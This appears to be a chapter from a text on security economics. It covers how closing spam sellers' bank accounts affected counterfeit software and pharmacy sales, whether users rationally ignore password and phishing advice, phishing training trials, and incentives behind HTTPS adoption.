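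Banks authorised 76 of the purchases and completed 56, and 49 of the orders arrived. The authorised purchases went through only 13 banks. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the goods, weighted by the amount of spam advertising each shop. This figure measures advertising rather than sales, so a programme that sent a lot of spam but had few customers would count heavily. It also assumes that all shops in a programme used the same bank, though there were only two exceptions among the test purchases.

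Domain registration was concentrated too, though less so. The larger difference was in how easily a seller could replace what it lost.

| What the seller loses | Concentration in 2010 | What a replacement takes |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | One registrar had sold almost 40% of the advertised domains | Minutes, and often under $1 when bought in bulk |
| Web server | One provider hosted just over 10% of the servers | Little time, and as little as $5 for 1,000 hijacked computers |
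| Bank account | Three banks served over 95% of the goods | Days or weeks, plus any money the old bank keeps |

A bank account is harder to replace because the shop's bank has to cover refunds if customers dispute their payments after the shop has disappeared. Many banks therefore refuse online pharmacies. A payment company that accepts such sellers may charge 10% or more of each sale, compared with under 2% for a low-risk shop. It also commonly holds back 10% of the seller's revenue for three to six months.

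Losing a domain name costs a seller a few dollars, but losing a bank account can cost far more. If a pharmacy takes $500,000 a month in card payments and its bank holds back 10% for six months, the bank has $300,000 of the pharmacy's money at any time. The bank may keep all of that money if it closes the account because of a crime.

Levchenko and colleagues kept ordering for four months after the main study. Many programmes changed banks, but only one new bank appeared.

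### When banks closed the accounts

Banks earned fees from sellers of spam-advertised goods, while other people dealt with the spam and trademark owners lost sales. Visa gave banks more reason to care about this in June 2011, when it classified online pharmacies as high-risk, demanded more checks on them and raised its fines for banks that broke its rules. Trademark owners could make a test purchase and complain to the card network, which identified the seller's bank and told it to act or face a fine.

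*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) examines what happened after complaints about affiliate programmes' accounts. It draws on 676 purchases attempted from 40 programmes over two years, and on records of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the account named in a complaint went out of use within 30 days. The table compares the results of the researchers' next purchase from these programmes with those from programmes whose accounts went out of use without a complaint.

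| Next purchase | Software, no complaint (44 accounts) | Software, complaint (16) | Pharmacy, no complaint (141) | Pharmacy, complaint (32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 41% | 13% | 35% | 9% |
| Went through another bank | 41% | 50% | 47% | 78% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 38% | 18% | 13% |

Complaints clearly drove sellers from one bank to another. They also seem to have stopped some software sellers from taking cards at all, though 16 accounts are too few to estimate how many. Complaints did not have this effect on pharmacies, which were slightly less likely to stop taking payments after a complaint than after losing an account for another reason. Having to change banks still hurt the pharmacies, because they lost sales in the meantime and probably also lost the money their old bank was holding.

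The better evidence on software is what the sellers told one another. In November 2011 a large software company began complaining about every programme that sold counterfeit software, and then about each new account a programme opened, so a bank that accepted one of these sellers could expect trouble almost immediately. One programme told its advertisers that it was closing while it looked for a new way to take payments. Within weeks a member of a Russian forum wrote that all the software programmes had closed, though a few survived. A Latvian bank that some of the programmes used also collapsed that month for unrelated reasons, but this can't explain why sellers kept losing accounts at other banks.

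Pharmacies suffered less, probably because the complaints against them were less thorough and they had more money for finding new banks. McCoy and colleagues measured whether sellers could take payments, not how much spam people received.

### How sellers adapted

Sellers tried to stop investigators from finding their banks. Some pharmacies telephoned new customers before charging them, and others demanded a scan of a driving licence or a prescription. These checks made test purchases harder but also drove away real customers. One advertiser complained that only about 10% of his orders were now going through.

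Two programmes that sold software avoided further action by dropping the complaining company's products and continuing to sell other companies' products. Only the owner of a trademark could complain about its misuse, so the company no longer had grounds to act. Some pharmacies similarly replaced Viagra with pills sold under the name of its active ingredient, sildenafil, although many customers may not have recognised that name. Trademark owners acted to protect their own sales, so recipients of spam benefited only while the two groups' interests coincided. Nobody had the same reason to pursue sellers of a herbal remedy with its own brand.

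Other sellers disguised what they were selling. In 2010 close to 90% of the pharmacy payments carried the correct code for medicines. By the last two months of the study, about 70% carried a false one, such as the code for cosmetics or groceries. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. Both practices broke the card networks' rules, so banks closed the accounts quickly once they knew, even without a complaint from a trademark owner.

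A few sellers offered other ways to pay, including bank transfers, PayPal and Bitcoin. By all accounts, these alternatives failed for software sellers. Someone buying cheap software can easily go elsewhere if the shop won't take a card. A ransomware victim who needs files back has a much stronger reason to learn to use cryptocurrency, so closing card accounts would do little to stop ransomware.

Points of control other than card payments can also be useful outside ordinary shopping. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found that disrupting payments could limit services that flood websites with traffic for a fee. Google (2015) reported that it had raised the black-market price of fake accounts by 30% to 40% by studying how criminals registered them in bulk.

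### Domain registrars

A registrar can suspend a domain name or take it back. By 2011 this had worked in individual cases, such as when China's national registry and the American registrar eNom acted against abusive domains. But in *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko and colleagues described these efforts as slow and political, because only the registrar or registry responsible for a domain could act and many were in different countries. They also cited a study of earlier attempts, *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, 2011), as finding that spammers showed "great agility" in getting around such measures.

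Low domain prices make it easy for spam advertisers to discard a domain as soon as spam filters recognise it. If an advertiser earns a 40% commission on a $100 order, one sale pays for 40 domains at $1 each, but would pay for only four at $10 each. A higher price for bulk purchases would therefore cost spammers far more than it would cost a bakery that needs one website, though it would also affect some honest companies that buy many names. A registrar has little reason to raise its price alone, because it would lose sales while others got most of the benefit.

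Since April 2024, ICANN, which accredits registrars for domains such as .com, has required them by contract to act when they have good evidence that somebody is using a domain for phishing, malware or a botnet. Spam counts only if it helps to deliver harms like these, so the duty doesn't cover an ordinary advertisement for counterfeit pills. It also doesn't cover national domains such as .ru, which the Pharmacy Express email used.

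The change gives careless registrars a reason to act on the abuse it covers, because they can lose their accreditation if they don't. But it doesn't raise the price of a replacement domain. The number of suspended domains is a poor measure of whether the change has worked by 2026, because it also rises when criminals keep replacing the domains they lose. Better measures would be whether malicious domains now stay online for less time and whether criminals pay more for them.

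### What everyone else spends

Spammers earn a tiny fraction of what other people spend on stopping them. In 2011 Detica, a subsidiary of the arms company BAE, claimed that cybercrime cost Britain £27 billion a year. Many people doubted this, and the chief scientific adviser at the Ministry of Defence asked for better numbers. Anderson, Barton and colleagues responded with *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), which separated the direct costs of each crime from its indirect costs and the cost of defending against it.

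Clayton (2020), one of the researchers, said in a talk that tax and benefit fraud cost each person hundreds of dollars, while frauds that had moved online, such as banking fraud, cost tens of dollars. Crimes that exist only because of computers cost about 10 cents, yet defence cost around $100. *Measuring the cost of cybercrime*, a Virus Bulletin abstract on the same study, gives a figure of only a few dollars for frauds that had moved online, but this doesn't change the large gap between the cost of defence and the cost of crimes that exist only because of computers.

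Rustock, a botnet, sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010. Anderson says that it earned its operators about $3.5 million, while fighting spam cost the world about $1 billion. The Virus Bulletin abstract and *Debunking cybercrime myths*, a post on the Cambridge researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, put the earnings at $2.7 million. A third of the $1 billion is $333 million, or $95 to $123 for each dollar Rustock earned, depending on the estimate. This roughly matches Anderson's figure of $100.

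Anderson concluded that governments should put more effort into arresting the criminals, since a small number of gangs commit many of these crimes. Britain allocated an extra £650 million to cybersecurity for 2011 to 2015, but the police got only £20 million of it. He also pointed out that companies selling spam filters have a lot of lobbying power and don't want their market to shrink.

The comparison shows that spam is an extremely wasteful crime. But spammers earn so little partly because of filters, so the comparison doesn't show that the money spent on filters is wasted. In the Storm experiment, mail servers accepted less than a quarter of the messages, and the large email services tested kept nearly all of them out of the inbox. If everyone stopped filtering, spammers would earn more and send more. A better test is whether the next million dollars would prevent more harm if spent on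 police or test purchases than on better filters. Test purchases are a strong candidate, since each costs tens of dollars and can close an account worth hundreds of thousands to the seller.

The researchers repeated the study in 2019, and Clayton reported "pretty much the same result", although computing had changed a great deal. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) adds that about half of all property crime now takes place online.

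### When a point of control works

Closing sellers' bank accounts worked against counterfeit software because sellers had few other banks to turn to, investigators could easily identify the current bank, and the card networks could fine a bank that ignored them. Only some of these conditions hold for domain registrars. Domains are even easier to identify because spam displays them to every recipient, and ICANN can put pressure on many registrars. But sellers can get a new domain so easily that suspending the old one achieves little.

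The conditions can change, because sellers look for other banks and make test purchases harder. Even so, a seller that moves to a bank with higher fees, or turns away most new customers to avoid investigators, earns less from the same spam, so the approach can still work. Its success depends on whether the seller can still make a profit after moving and whether someone keeps following it. The software company kept following sellers, but McCoy and colleagues warned that closing accounts "here and there" mostly just raises sellers' costs.

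### Wrongful blocking and private censorship

Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American banks could refuse certain kinds of online card payment, such as those for medicines, when the money would go to a bank known to serve spammers. They expected this to be faster than complaining to the sellers' banks, since investigators could update a list of such banks faster than sellers could open new accounts. Card companies had already done something similar with online gambling. But an honest pharmacy that used a listed bank would lose its American customers too.

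Whether these goods should be sold is also disputed. Levchenko and colleagues noted that selling them may be legal where the banks are located. Spammers argued that they met a real need in the West and that efforts to stop them mainly protected Western companies. That argument is self-serving, but some people do buy medicines abroad because they can't afford the local price. A card network that cuts off the seller stops these people from buying there, without a decision by a court or parliament.

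The payment blockade of WikiLeaks shows how far this power can reach. In December 2010, soon after WikiLeaks began publishing secret American diplomatic cables, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to it, although no court had ordered them to. In 2012 an Icelandic court ruled that a payment company had wrongly cancelled its contract with the firm that collected card donations for WikiLeaks, but the ruling came too late to recover the donations people had been unable to make.

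The payment blockade of WikiLeaks and the campaign against counterfeit software were both effective because few other companies could take the payments. Complaints about counterfeits relied on a test purchase, a trademark owner's statement that the seller had no licence, and a published rule against such sales, but the decision to block WikiLeaks was not based on comparable evidence of an illegal sale. Neither WikiLeaks nor the software sellers had an independent hearing, so an honest shop could also lose its account over a false complaint.

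The threat of fines gives banks a reason to close too many accounts, much as the British refund rule gives them a reason to block too many payments, because honest customers bear most of the harm from these mistakes. Making banks pay for wrongful closures would give them a reason to check complaints. Another remedy would be to let sellers appeal to somebody independent. A slow appeal could give a counterfeiter time to find another bank, but the seller's current bank could keep accepting payments and hold the money until the appeal ended. The delay would then be no use to a counterfeiter, and an honest shop would eventually get its money, provided it could pay its suppliers in the meantime.

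## Passwords and phishing: why users ignore security advice

A bank can tell its customers to check every web address and to choose a different password for every account. The advice costs the bank almost nothing, because the customers spend the time following it. Most of them ignore it. Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that they are being sensible, rather than lazy as security experts have often called them, because the effort of following such advice usually outweighs the losses it prevents.

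If Herley is right, users who decline these precautions are not underinvesting, because the precautions wouldn't be worthwhile even counting everyone's losses. This differs from the case of the shopkeeper with the camera, who declined updates that were worthwhile by that measure.

### A minute a day

In phishing, a criminal imitates a bank or another trusted organisation to get people's passwords. Banks told customers to watch for fake web addresses, so criminals made the fakes harder to spot. For example, they replaced a letter in PayPal's address with a numeral, and later they put the whole genuine address at the start of a longer one that belonged to them. To recognise the fakes, customers had to learn how web addresses work.

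Suppose this checking takes each user a minute a day. Herley counted 180 million American adults online and valued their time at twice the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour:

180 million × $14.50 × 365/60 ≈ $15.9 billion a year

He put phishing losses in the United States at $60 million a year. Advice that prevented all of them would therefore save the average user 33 cents a year and cost her $88 in time. If 0.37% of users fall for phishing each year and each spends 10 hours sorting it out, their lost time adds $96 million to the losses, but the advice still costs about 100 times as much as phishing does.

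The estimate depends less on the wage than on the minute a day, which Herley assumed rather than measured. Using the minimum wage itself would only halve the cost. But if users checked the address only when an email asked them to log in, they might spend five seconds a day, which would reduce the total cost to $1.3 billion.

The size of the loss matters just as much. In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3, 2026) received 191,561 complaints about phishing and spoofing. CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026) puts the losses at $215 million. IC3 lists another $3 billion under business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as a supplier or manager to get a company to send money. Many victims never complain to the FBI, and the Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans' true losses to online crime are over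 seven times the reported ones, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes in 2025* (2026).

The table keeps Herley's population and wage and changes only the loss. The last column shows how much time a day the advice could take and still break even if it prevented the entire loss.

| Loss counted | Amount per year | Cost of a minute a day, as a multiple of the loss | Break-even time per day |
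|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, Herley's estimate | $60 million | 265 | 0.2 seconds |
| The same, with victims' time | $156 million | 102 | 0.6 seconds |
| Phishing reported in 2025 | $215 million | 74 | 0.8 seconds |
| Phishing and business email compromise reported in 2025 | $3.2 billion | 5 | 12 seconds |
| The same, multiplied by seven | $22.5 billion | 0.7 | 85 seconds |

For phishing alone, Herley's conclusion easily holds. More people are online now and wages have risen, so updating those figures would strengthen it. The last row would reverse the conclusion only if spending a minute a day reading web addresses prevented more than 70% of the losses. It couldn't, because a fake invoice often contains no link. The multiple of seven may also be too high for companies, which are probably more likely than individuals to report a large theft.

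Other advice is easily worth the effort. A company that phones a supplier to check whenever an email gives new bank details might spend five minutes on a few days a year, and could avoid losing the whole payment.

Current losses are also a poor upper limit on what advice could save. They are low partly because some people already check addresses and banks already block suspicious payments. The calculation shows that persuading everyone else to spend a minute a day would be wasteful, but not what would happen if the people who already check addresses stopped.

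### Who bears the loss

An individual user has even less to gain than these totals suggest, because banks absorb most of the loss. American rules limit a customer's liability for an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50 if she reports it within two days of discovering it, even if she was careless. Herley concluded that she gains almost nothing financially from avoiding phishing.

This argument is separate from the one about the daily minute, and it supports a different conclusion. If a user ignores advice only because her bank covers the losses, following it might still be worthwhile for society as a whole. The argument based on the $15.9 billion figure is stronger because it compares users' time with everybody's losses, including the banks'.

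Herley made a similar case about password rules. The average user had about 25 accounts but only 6.5 passwords, so using a different password for each account would mean remembering nearly four times as many. A six-digit PIN can be enough if a website locks the account after a few wrong guesses, and even the strongest password doesn't help someone who types it into a fake site. Herley also thought that reusing passwords added little risk. That is much less true now, because criminals routinely try passwords stolen from one site on others.

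### The compliance budget

Even if each rule is reasonable, employees have to follow all of them at once. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't comply with security policies. They found that people weigh the drawbacks and benefits to themselves, and have a "compliance budget", a limited amount of effort they will give to security before they start to ignore it.

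Suppose a nurse will put up with ten minutes of security work a day, and passwords and screen locks already take nine. If her hospital adds a two-minute rule about encrypting files, she will drop something, and it may be a more useful rule than the new one. The hospital then loses whatever protection the dropped rule gave, and the manager who wrote the new one may never notice.

Seventeen interviews can reveal people's reasons, but they can't measure the size of the budget or show that it has a fixed limit. People may also say they didn't have time because it sounds better than saying they didn't care. A later study, *Comply or die is dead*, analysed interviews with 126 employees and again found that people saw security as conflicting with their work. The larger sample helps, but the evidence still comes from interviews. A better test would be to remove one rule and see whether people follow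 the others more often.

### When people know the odds

Outside a laboratory, users seldom know how likely an attack is or how much a precaution would help. In *Dancing Pigs or Externalities*, Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018) gave participants both pieces of information. They recruited 150 online workers to log in to a mock bank over five days and let them keep whatever remained in their accounts, up to $5. A script "hacked" accounts at random and emptied them.

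The site told each participant whether the risk was 1%, 20% or 50%. It then offered two-factor authentication, which requires a code sent to the user's phone as well as a password, and told participants whether it would stop 50% or 90% of attacks. With the highest risk and the better protection, the code saved an expected $2.25 ($5 × 0.5 × 0.9). With the lowest risk and the weaker protection, it saved 2.5 cents. The researchers valued participants' time at $4.97 an hour, so 2.5 cents was worth about 18 seconds of it.

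Participants made the better choice 48% of the time. When they played again under newly assigned conditions, the figure rose to 58%, though only 107 people finished that round. Neither figure is impressive for a yes-or-no decision, since random guessing would be right about half the time.

In the first round, 67% of those at the lowest risk turned on protection that wasn't worth their time, while 37% of those at the highest risk declined it even though it was worth the time. These figures are hard to reconcile with the researchers' regression, in which people who saw a higher risk were more likely to use the code. Habit also mattered a lot, and people who used the code in the first round usually used it again. The calculation may undervalue the code, because the script ran every evening but the researchers counted the risk only once.

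Herley infers from users' neglect of security advice that following it takes more effort than it is worth. The experiment weakens that inference, because many people chose badly even when they knew the odds. It doesn't affect his arithmetic, which doesn't depend on users' judgment.

Redmiles and colleagues also worked out what would happen if an online job platform offered the code to its workers. If every worker had to use it, the cost would exceed the benefit by $126 a week per 1,000 workers. If only those with enough at stake used it, they would gain $96. The researchers chose the hacking risks behind these figures fairly arbitrarily, but the comparison illustrates why the same advice can be good for one person and bad for another.

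### Hundreds of top priorities

Choosing the right precautions is harder when there are hundreds of them. For *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web* (2020), Redmiles, Warford and colleagues collected 1,264 online documents about security and privacy and found 374 distinct pieces of advice for ordinary users. They then asked 1,586 members of the public and 41 security professionals to assess the advice.

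Most of the advice was reasonably easy to understand and act on, but hard to rank. The professionals considered 89% of it effective and placed 118 pieces among the top five things a user should do. Members of the public placed 146 among their top three. Only three professionals judged the effectiveness of each item, so another panel might have given somewhat different answers, but it would be unlikely to reduce 118 priorities to five.

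Advisers have little reason to shorten their list of security rules. A manager who drops a rule may be blamed for a later breach, but nobody will thank him for the time employees save. His rules take up other people's time, which is an externality, so he asks for too much of it.

### Does phishing training work?

Many employers send staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested this on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. Each employee received one fake email a month for eight months in 2023.

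The hospital randomly assigned employees to five groups. The control group saw only an error page if they clicked. The other four groups saw either a page of advice or an interactive exercise, and each of these was either general or specific to the email that had fooled them. The table shows the percentage who clicked on some of the ten emails, with a simple average across the four training groups.

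| Subject of the email | Control group | Training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |
| Average of all ten emails | 13.8% | 12.0% |

Training reduced clicks by 1.7 percentage points on average. The effect was statistically significant but much smaller than the differences in click rates between emails, so employers can easily overrate training. If a company sends the vacation email in January and the password email in June, clicks will fall sharply even if nobody has learned anything.

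Training helps even less against an attacker who needs only one employee to click. If he sends an average phishing email to 20 people who decide independently, training reduces the chance that at least one clicks from about 95% to 92%. By the end of the trial, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

Employees completed only 24% of the training sessions, and more than half of the sessions lasted under 10 seconds. People who had seen the training before were no less likely to complete it, so growing fatigue doesn't seem to be the cause. Employees had little to lose, because the hospital had promised that their results would not affect their jobs.

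Employees who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who received one but didn't complete it, though conscientious people may have been more likely to finish. Employees who completed several pages of static advice did worse with each additional page. Ho and colleagues suggest that the pages themselves may be partly responsible, but employees could complete several only by clicking on several fake emails, so they may already have been more prone to clicking.

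The hospital also required a yearly security course. How recently an employee had taken it made no significant difference to whether she clicked.

Other controlled trials in workplaces have been similarly discouraging. According to Ho and colleagues, a 15-month study of 14,000 employees by Lain and others found that trained employees did worse than untrained ones. In a smaller follow-up, training worked no better than emails warning staff of the consequences of failing another test. Earlier laboratory studies found larger benefits, but their volunteers had agreed to spend time on the training, sometimes up to 15 minutes.

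These results concern only clicks. The hospital trial did not measure whether employees then typed in a password, or whether training made them report a real attack faster. An employer might still value training if it improves reporting, but would need evidence that it does.

### Moving the work to computers

Official guidance no longer includes some of the rules Herley criticised. For years, many organisations made people change their passwords every few months. People made small, predictable changes, such as adding one to the number at the end, so a criminal who knew the old password could often guess the new one. In 2017 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advised against routine changes, and in 2025 it prohibited them for systems that follow its guidelines. A site should still require a new password when there is evidence that someone has stolen the old one.

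NIST also turned against rules requiring a mix of letters, digits and symbols. It recommended instead that sites reject passwords that appear on lists of common or stolen ones, and limit the number of wrong guesses. Both measures run automatically and take up the user's time only if she chooses a bad password.

People can keep believing old security advice after newer guidance has withdrawn it. When Redmiles and colleagues surveyed professionals in 2019, some still said that failing to change passwords was harmful.

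Password managers create and remember a different password for each site, and typically fill it in only at the address where the user saved it. The software therefore checks the address for the user, a task that would take a minute a day in Herley's example. A determined user can still copy the password into a fake site by hand. After the hospital trial, the researchers recommended password managers and two-factor authentication over more training, according to HR Dive.

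*Passkeys* replace the password. The user's device creates a pair of linked cryptographic keys for a site, gives the site the public key and keeps the private key secret. When she logs in, the site sends a random challenge. She unlocks her device with a fingerprint or a PIN, the device signs the challenge with the private key, and the site checks the signature with the public key. Each passkey works only for its own site, so a fake site can't obtain a usable signature, and the user has no password to reveal. A thief who steals the site's public keys can't log in with them either.

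If a bank spends $1 million to add passkeys for a million customers, society recovers the cost once each customer has saved about four minutes, valued at Herley's $14.50 an hour. Customers get the saved time, but the bank has its own reasons to act, including the cost of password resets. Herley estimated that helping 10% of Wells Fargo's 48 million customers reset a password, at $10 each, would cost $48 million, nearly as much as his figure for all American phishing losses.

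Passkeys also have limits. Many sites keep passwords as a backup, which criminals can attack instead. A customer who loses her devices also needs another way to log in, which a thief may be able to exploit. And no login system can protect somebody who logs in correctly and then sends her savings to a criminal.

*Human aspects of cyber security* (2018) argues more generally for secure defaults, on the grounds that people are more likely to act securely if doing anything else takes more effort. By that standard, a site that hides passkeys in its settings menu falls short, because users have to find and set them up themselves.

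### Rare large losses and harm to others

Herley's argument relies on averages, but it can still hold for people who reasonably worry about disasters. Losing $10,000 can hurt more than a thousand times as much as losing $10, which is why people buy insurance that costs more than they expect to get back. Suppose a user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10,000 in a year. Her expected loss is $10, and she might sensibly pay $20 to avoid it. But spending a minute a day on security advice would use $88 worth of her time over the year.

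Users may also misjudge the danger, since even experts know little about it. In slides on their study of online advice, Redmiles and colleagues quote estimates of American phishing losses from $61 million to $3 billion a year. Losses of $3 billion would justify each of Herley's users spending 11 seconds a day on avoiding phishing, instead of a fraction of a second. People who keep their life savings online or control a company's payments have more to lose than the average user and should spend more time on precautions. That is a good reason to give them specific advice, but not to give everybody the same long list.

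A stronger objection is that careless users harm other people. Infected home computers attack strangers, and a hospital employee who gives away her password can expose patients' records. Herley's $60 million includes banks' phishing losses but not these harms.

Suppose a hospital's 20,000 employees would each spend a minute a day on security checks, 250 days a year. At $30 an hour, their time would cost $2.5 million a year. If a serious attack would cost the hospital and its patients $50 million, the checks would be worthwhile if they reduced the yearly chance of an attack by more than five percentage points. An employee who bears almost none of that loss may still skip them, so in this case bad incentives could cause underinvestment in security.

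But even if the potential harm justifies spending $2.5 million, the hospital shouldn't necessarily spend it on employees' vigilance. In the San Diego trial, 12% of trained employees still clicked on the average fake email. The hospital is probably the least-cost avoider, because it chooses the login system and so can protect every account at once.

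## Web encryption: getting a protective standard adopted

A web user cannot encrypt her connection to a news site unless the site's owner has turned encryption on. HTTPS, the encrypted form of the protocol that carries web pages, stops people between the reader and the site from seeing what she reads, altering it or posing as the site. The browser company Netscape introduced it in the mid-1990s, and shops and banks used it to protect card numbers and passwords. Most other sites went without it for another twenty years. Their owners would have had to pay for it, but their readers suffered most of the harm from not having it, such as government surveillance and advertisements that internet providers inserted into pages.

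That insecurity has largely ended. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 30% to 45% of page visits in Google's Chrome browser used HTTPS in 2015, and 95% to 99% by around 2020. The share has barely risen since. Figures for 2014 are patchier. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues) found that HTTPS made up about 20% of the web traffic crossing one Japanese link in January 2014, but Japan encrypted less than most countries.

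### Why nobody wants to go first

A site that adopts a security standard pays at once, but may get most of the benefit only after others have joined. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, modelled this problem. In the simplest version, everyone pays the same cost *c* to adopt and gets a benefit *B*(*x*), which grows with *x*, the fraction of users who have adopted. People adopt only when

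*B*(*x*) > *c*

If the benefit of adopting a protective standard is initially lower than the cost, nobody adopts it, even if everyone would gain by adopting it together. Once enough users have adopted it for the benefit to exceed the cost, the rest follow without further help. The network effects that reward software vendors for shipping early also make it hard to replace an insecure protocol that everybody already uses.

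Suppose a standard costs each website €30 a year and is worth €1 a year to it for every 1% of websites that have adopted, because browsers can be more suspicious of the remaining sites as more sites join. Adopting is then worthwhile only once more than 30% of sites have done so. If every site adopted, each would be €70 better off, but the first to adopt would lose almost €30. A sponsor could lower this tipping point to 8% by cutting the cost to €8, or browsers could lower it to 20% by showing a warning that costs each remaining site €10 worth of visitors.

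| Change | Cost of adopting | Penalty avoided | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €30 | €0 | 30% |
| Warning | €30 | €10 | 20% |
| Lower cost | €8 | €0 | 8% |
| Both | €8 | €10 | None, because even the first site gains about €2 |

In this example neither change would start adoption alone, but together they would. (Ozment and Schechter preferred a curve in which each new adopter adds less benefit than the one before. This lowers the tipping point but doesn't remove the problem.)

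Forcing some users to adopt a standard can also work if there are enough of them. Visa and Mastercard required online shops to use HTTPS, but if shops were 5% of the sites in the example, adoption would stop at 5% in each of the first three rows. Ozment and Schechter thought HTTPS had stalled in this way, with fewer than 300,000 certificates in use when there were 40 million .com names. By contrast, SSH, a secure way to control a server remotely, spread easily because an organisation could switch its own staff and servers to it and get nearly the full benefit at once.

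The model fits HTTPS imperfectly because browsers already supported HTTPS, so a shop could protect its customers even if no other site encrypted anything. But how strictly browsers could treat an unencrypted page depended on how widely other sites used encryption. A browser often can't tell whether a site never encrypts or an attacker has removed the encryption. With 98% of page visits encrypted, a warning on every unencrypted page would appear in 2 of every 100 visits. When only 40% were encrypted, it would have appeared in 60 of every 100, and people would have learned to ignore it.

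### What changed after 2014

To use HTTPS, a site needs a certificate, in which an organisation that browsers trust confirms that a cryptographic key belongs to that site. *Let's Encrypt*, by Aas, Barnes and colleagues, reports that the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 a year for one domain name in 2015. Installing a certificate often took over an hour, and owners had to replace it every year or so. About 20% of certificates expired before anyone renewed them. The security researcher Scott Helme says that many hosting companies also charged extra for HTTPS, and that owners of sites with advertisements feared browser warnings if the advertisements were not encrypted too.

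The main changes came in this order:

| Date | Change | Effect on a site's owner |
|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | Google ranks encrypted sites slightly higher in search results | Penalises delay |
| From 2015 | Browsers reserve some new features, such as tools that let a site work offline, for encrypted sites | Penalises delay |
| December 2015 | Let's Encrypt opens to the public | Lowers cost |
| January 2017 | Chrome and Firefox begin warning about unencrypted pages that ask for passwords | Penalises delay |
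| July 2018 | Chrome marks all unencrypted pages "Not secure" | Penalises delay |
| October 2026 (planned) | Chrome asks permission before a first visit to an unencrypted public site | Penalises delay |

Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service, made certificates free and automatic. Software on the site's server requests a certificate, and the service issues it after checking that the server controls the domain name, for example by asking it to display a particular file. Certificates last only 90 days, which encourages owners to let the software renew them.

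The service expected to spend about $3.3 million in 2019. Its certificates covered 155 million names at the start of that year, so this was about two cents per name, excluding donated services. Sponsors paid for it, which makes it a subsidy in Ozment and Schechter's terms. Criminals can get free certificates too, and by some measures more than half of phishing sites now use HTTPS, which secures the connection but doesn't verify that the site is honest.

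### Which changes mattered

The search ranking boost for HTTPS probably did little by itself. Google called it "a very lightweight signal", and Felt and colleagues found that 20 months after it began, only 5% of a million popular sites sent visitors to HTTPS by default. The figure reached 10% by February 2017.

Browser warnings came too late to explain the early growth, because more than half of desktop page visits already used HTTPS by February 2017. They could explain some of the later rise to 95%, but free certificates were spreading at the same time.

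The effect of Let's Encrypt is easy to overstate. ISRG, the organisation that runs it, reports that encrypted page visits rose from 39% to over 80% in the four years after Let's Encrypt issued its first certificates (ISRG, 2019). But in 2019 Let's Encrypt certificates secured only 3.6% of new connections in a test version of Firefox. Most traffic goes to large sites, for which a $178 certificate was a trivial expense. Felt and colleagues attribute those sites' adoption of encryption to public demand and the features that browsers had reserved for encrypted sites, though they did not test this.

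Let's Encrypt mattered much more for small sites than for large ones. Most sites that adopted it were new to HTTPS, but among sites that had stayed popular since 2015, three quarters of those using it had previously encrypted with a certificate from another issuer. About half of the domains using Let's Encrypt got their certificates through cPanel, a control panel common among hosting companies, so many owners may have done very little themselves.

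A government order provides clearer evidence for penalties. In June 2015 the White House required federal agencies to encrypt their public websites. 18F (2017), a government technology team, found that the share of federal sites using HTTPS rose from a clear minority to a clear majority, overtaking the private sector. Private companies could get the same free certificates and their visitors used the same browsers, so the order probably caused much of the difference.

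Differences between countries are harder to explain, because certificates cost the same in Japan and South Korea as in the United States, and browsers applied the same rules. In February 2017, 63% of American page visits in Chrome on Windows used HTTPS, compared with 36% in Japan and 29% in South Korea.

Some website owners also seem to have overestimated the drawbacks of encryption. CNET, a technology news site, had worried that it would slow its pages, hurt its search ranking and reduce its advertising income. According to Justia's account of a 2017 conference, all three improved after CNET switched.

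### A lower price or a better tool?

HTTPS existed for about twenty years before it became the default, so missing technology can't be the whole reason most sites were insecure. The order to federal agencies also shows that many site owners could encrypt once they had to. Both facts support the incentive explanation.

But Let's Encrypt was an engineering advance as well as a price cut. StartCom had offered free certificates for non-commercial sites since 2011, without comparable results. Its certificates came with restrictions and a cancellation charge, so this isn't a clean test of price alone. Aas and colleagues argue that free certificates and automation depend on each other. A free service can't afford staff to check millions of requests, and a hosting company can't easily automate certificates for all its customers if it has to pay for each one. Encryption also used to take a lot of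 computing power, which Ozment and Schechter counted as a cost in 2006. By 2019, better computers and software had made that cost negligible for most sites.

Weak incentives and technical difficulty both help explain the remaining unencrypted visits. Most are to private addresses, such as a home router's settings page. The obstacle there is technical, because many routers use the same address, so no certificate authority can confirm who owns it. Public sites can get a free certificate. Thompson and colleagues say that for many of the companies responsible for most of the other unencrypted visits, the move to encryption isn't especially hard but "simply has not received attention". Chrome's planned warning gives those companies a reason to pay attention.

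### Signed domain names

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name such as example.com into a numerical address. DNSSEC lets the owner of a name sign its records, so that the server that looks up names for users can detect a forged answer. Ozment and Schechter expected government mandates, subsidised software and useful companion standards to bring DNSSEC into widespread use among those who would benefit, though they didn't predict how quickly.

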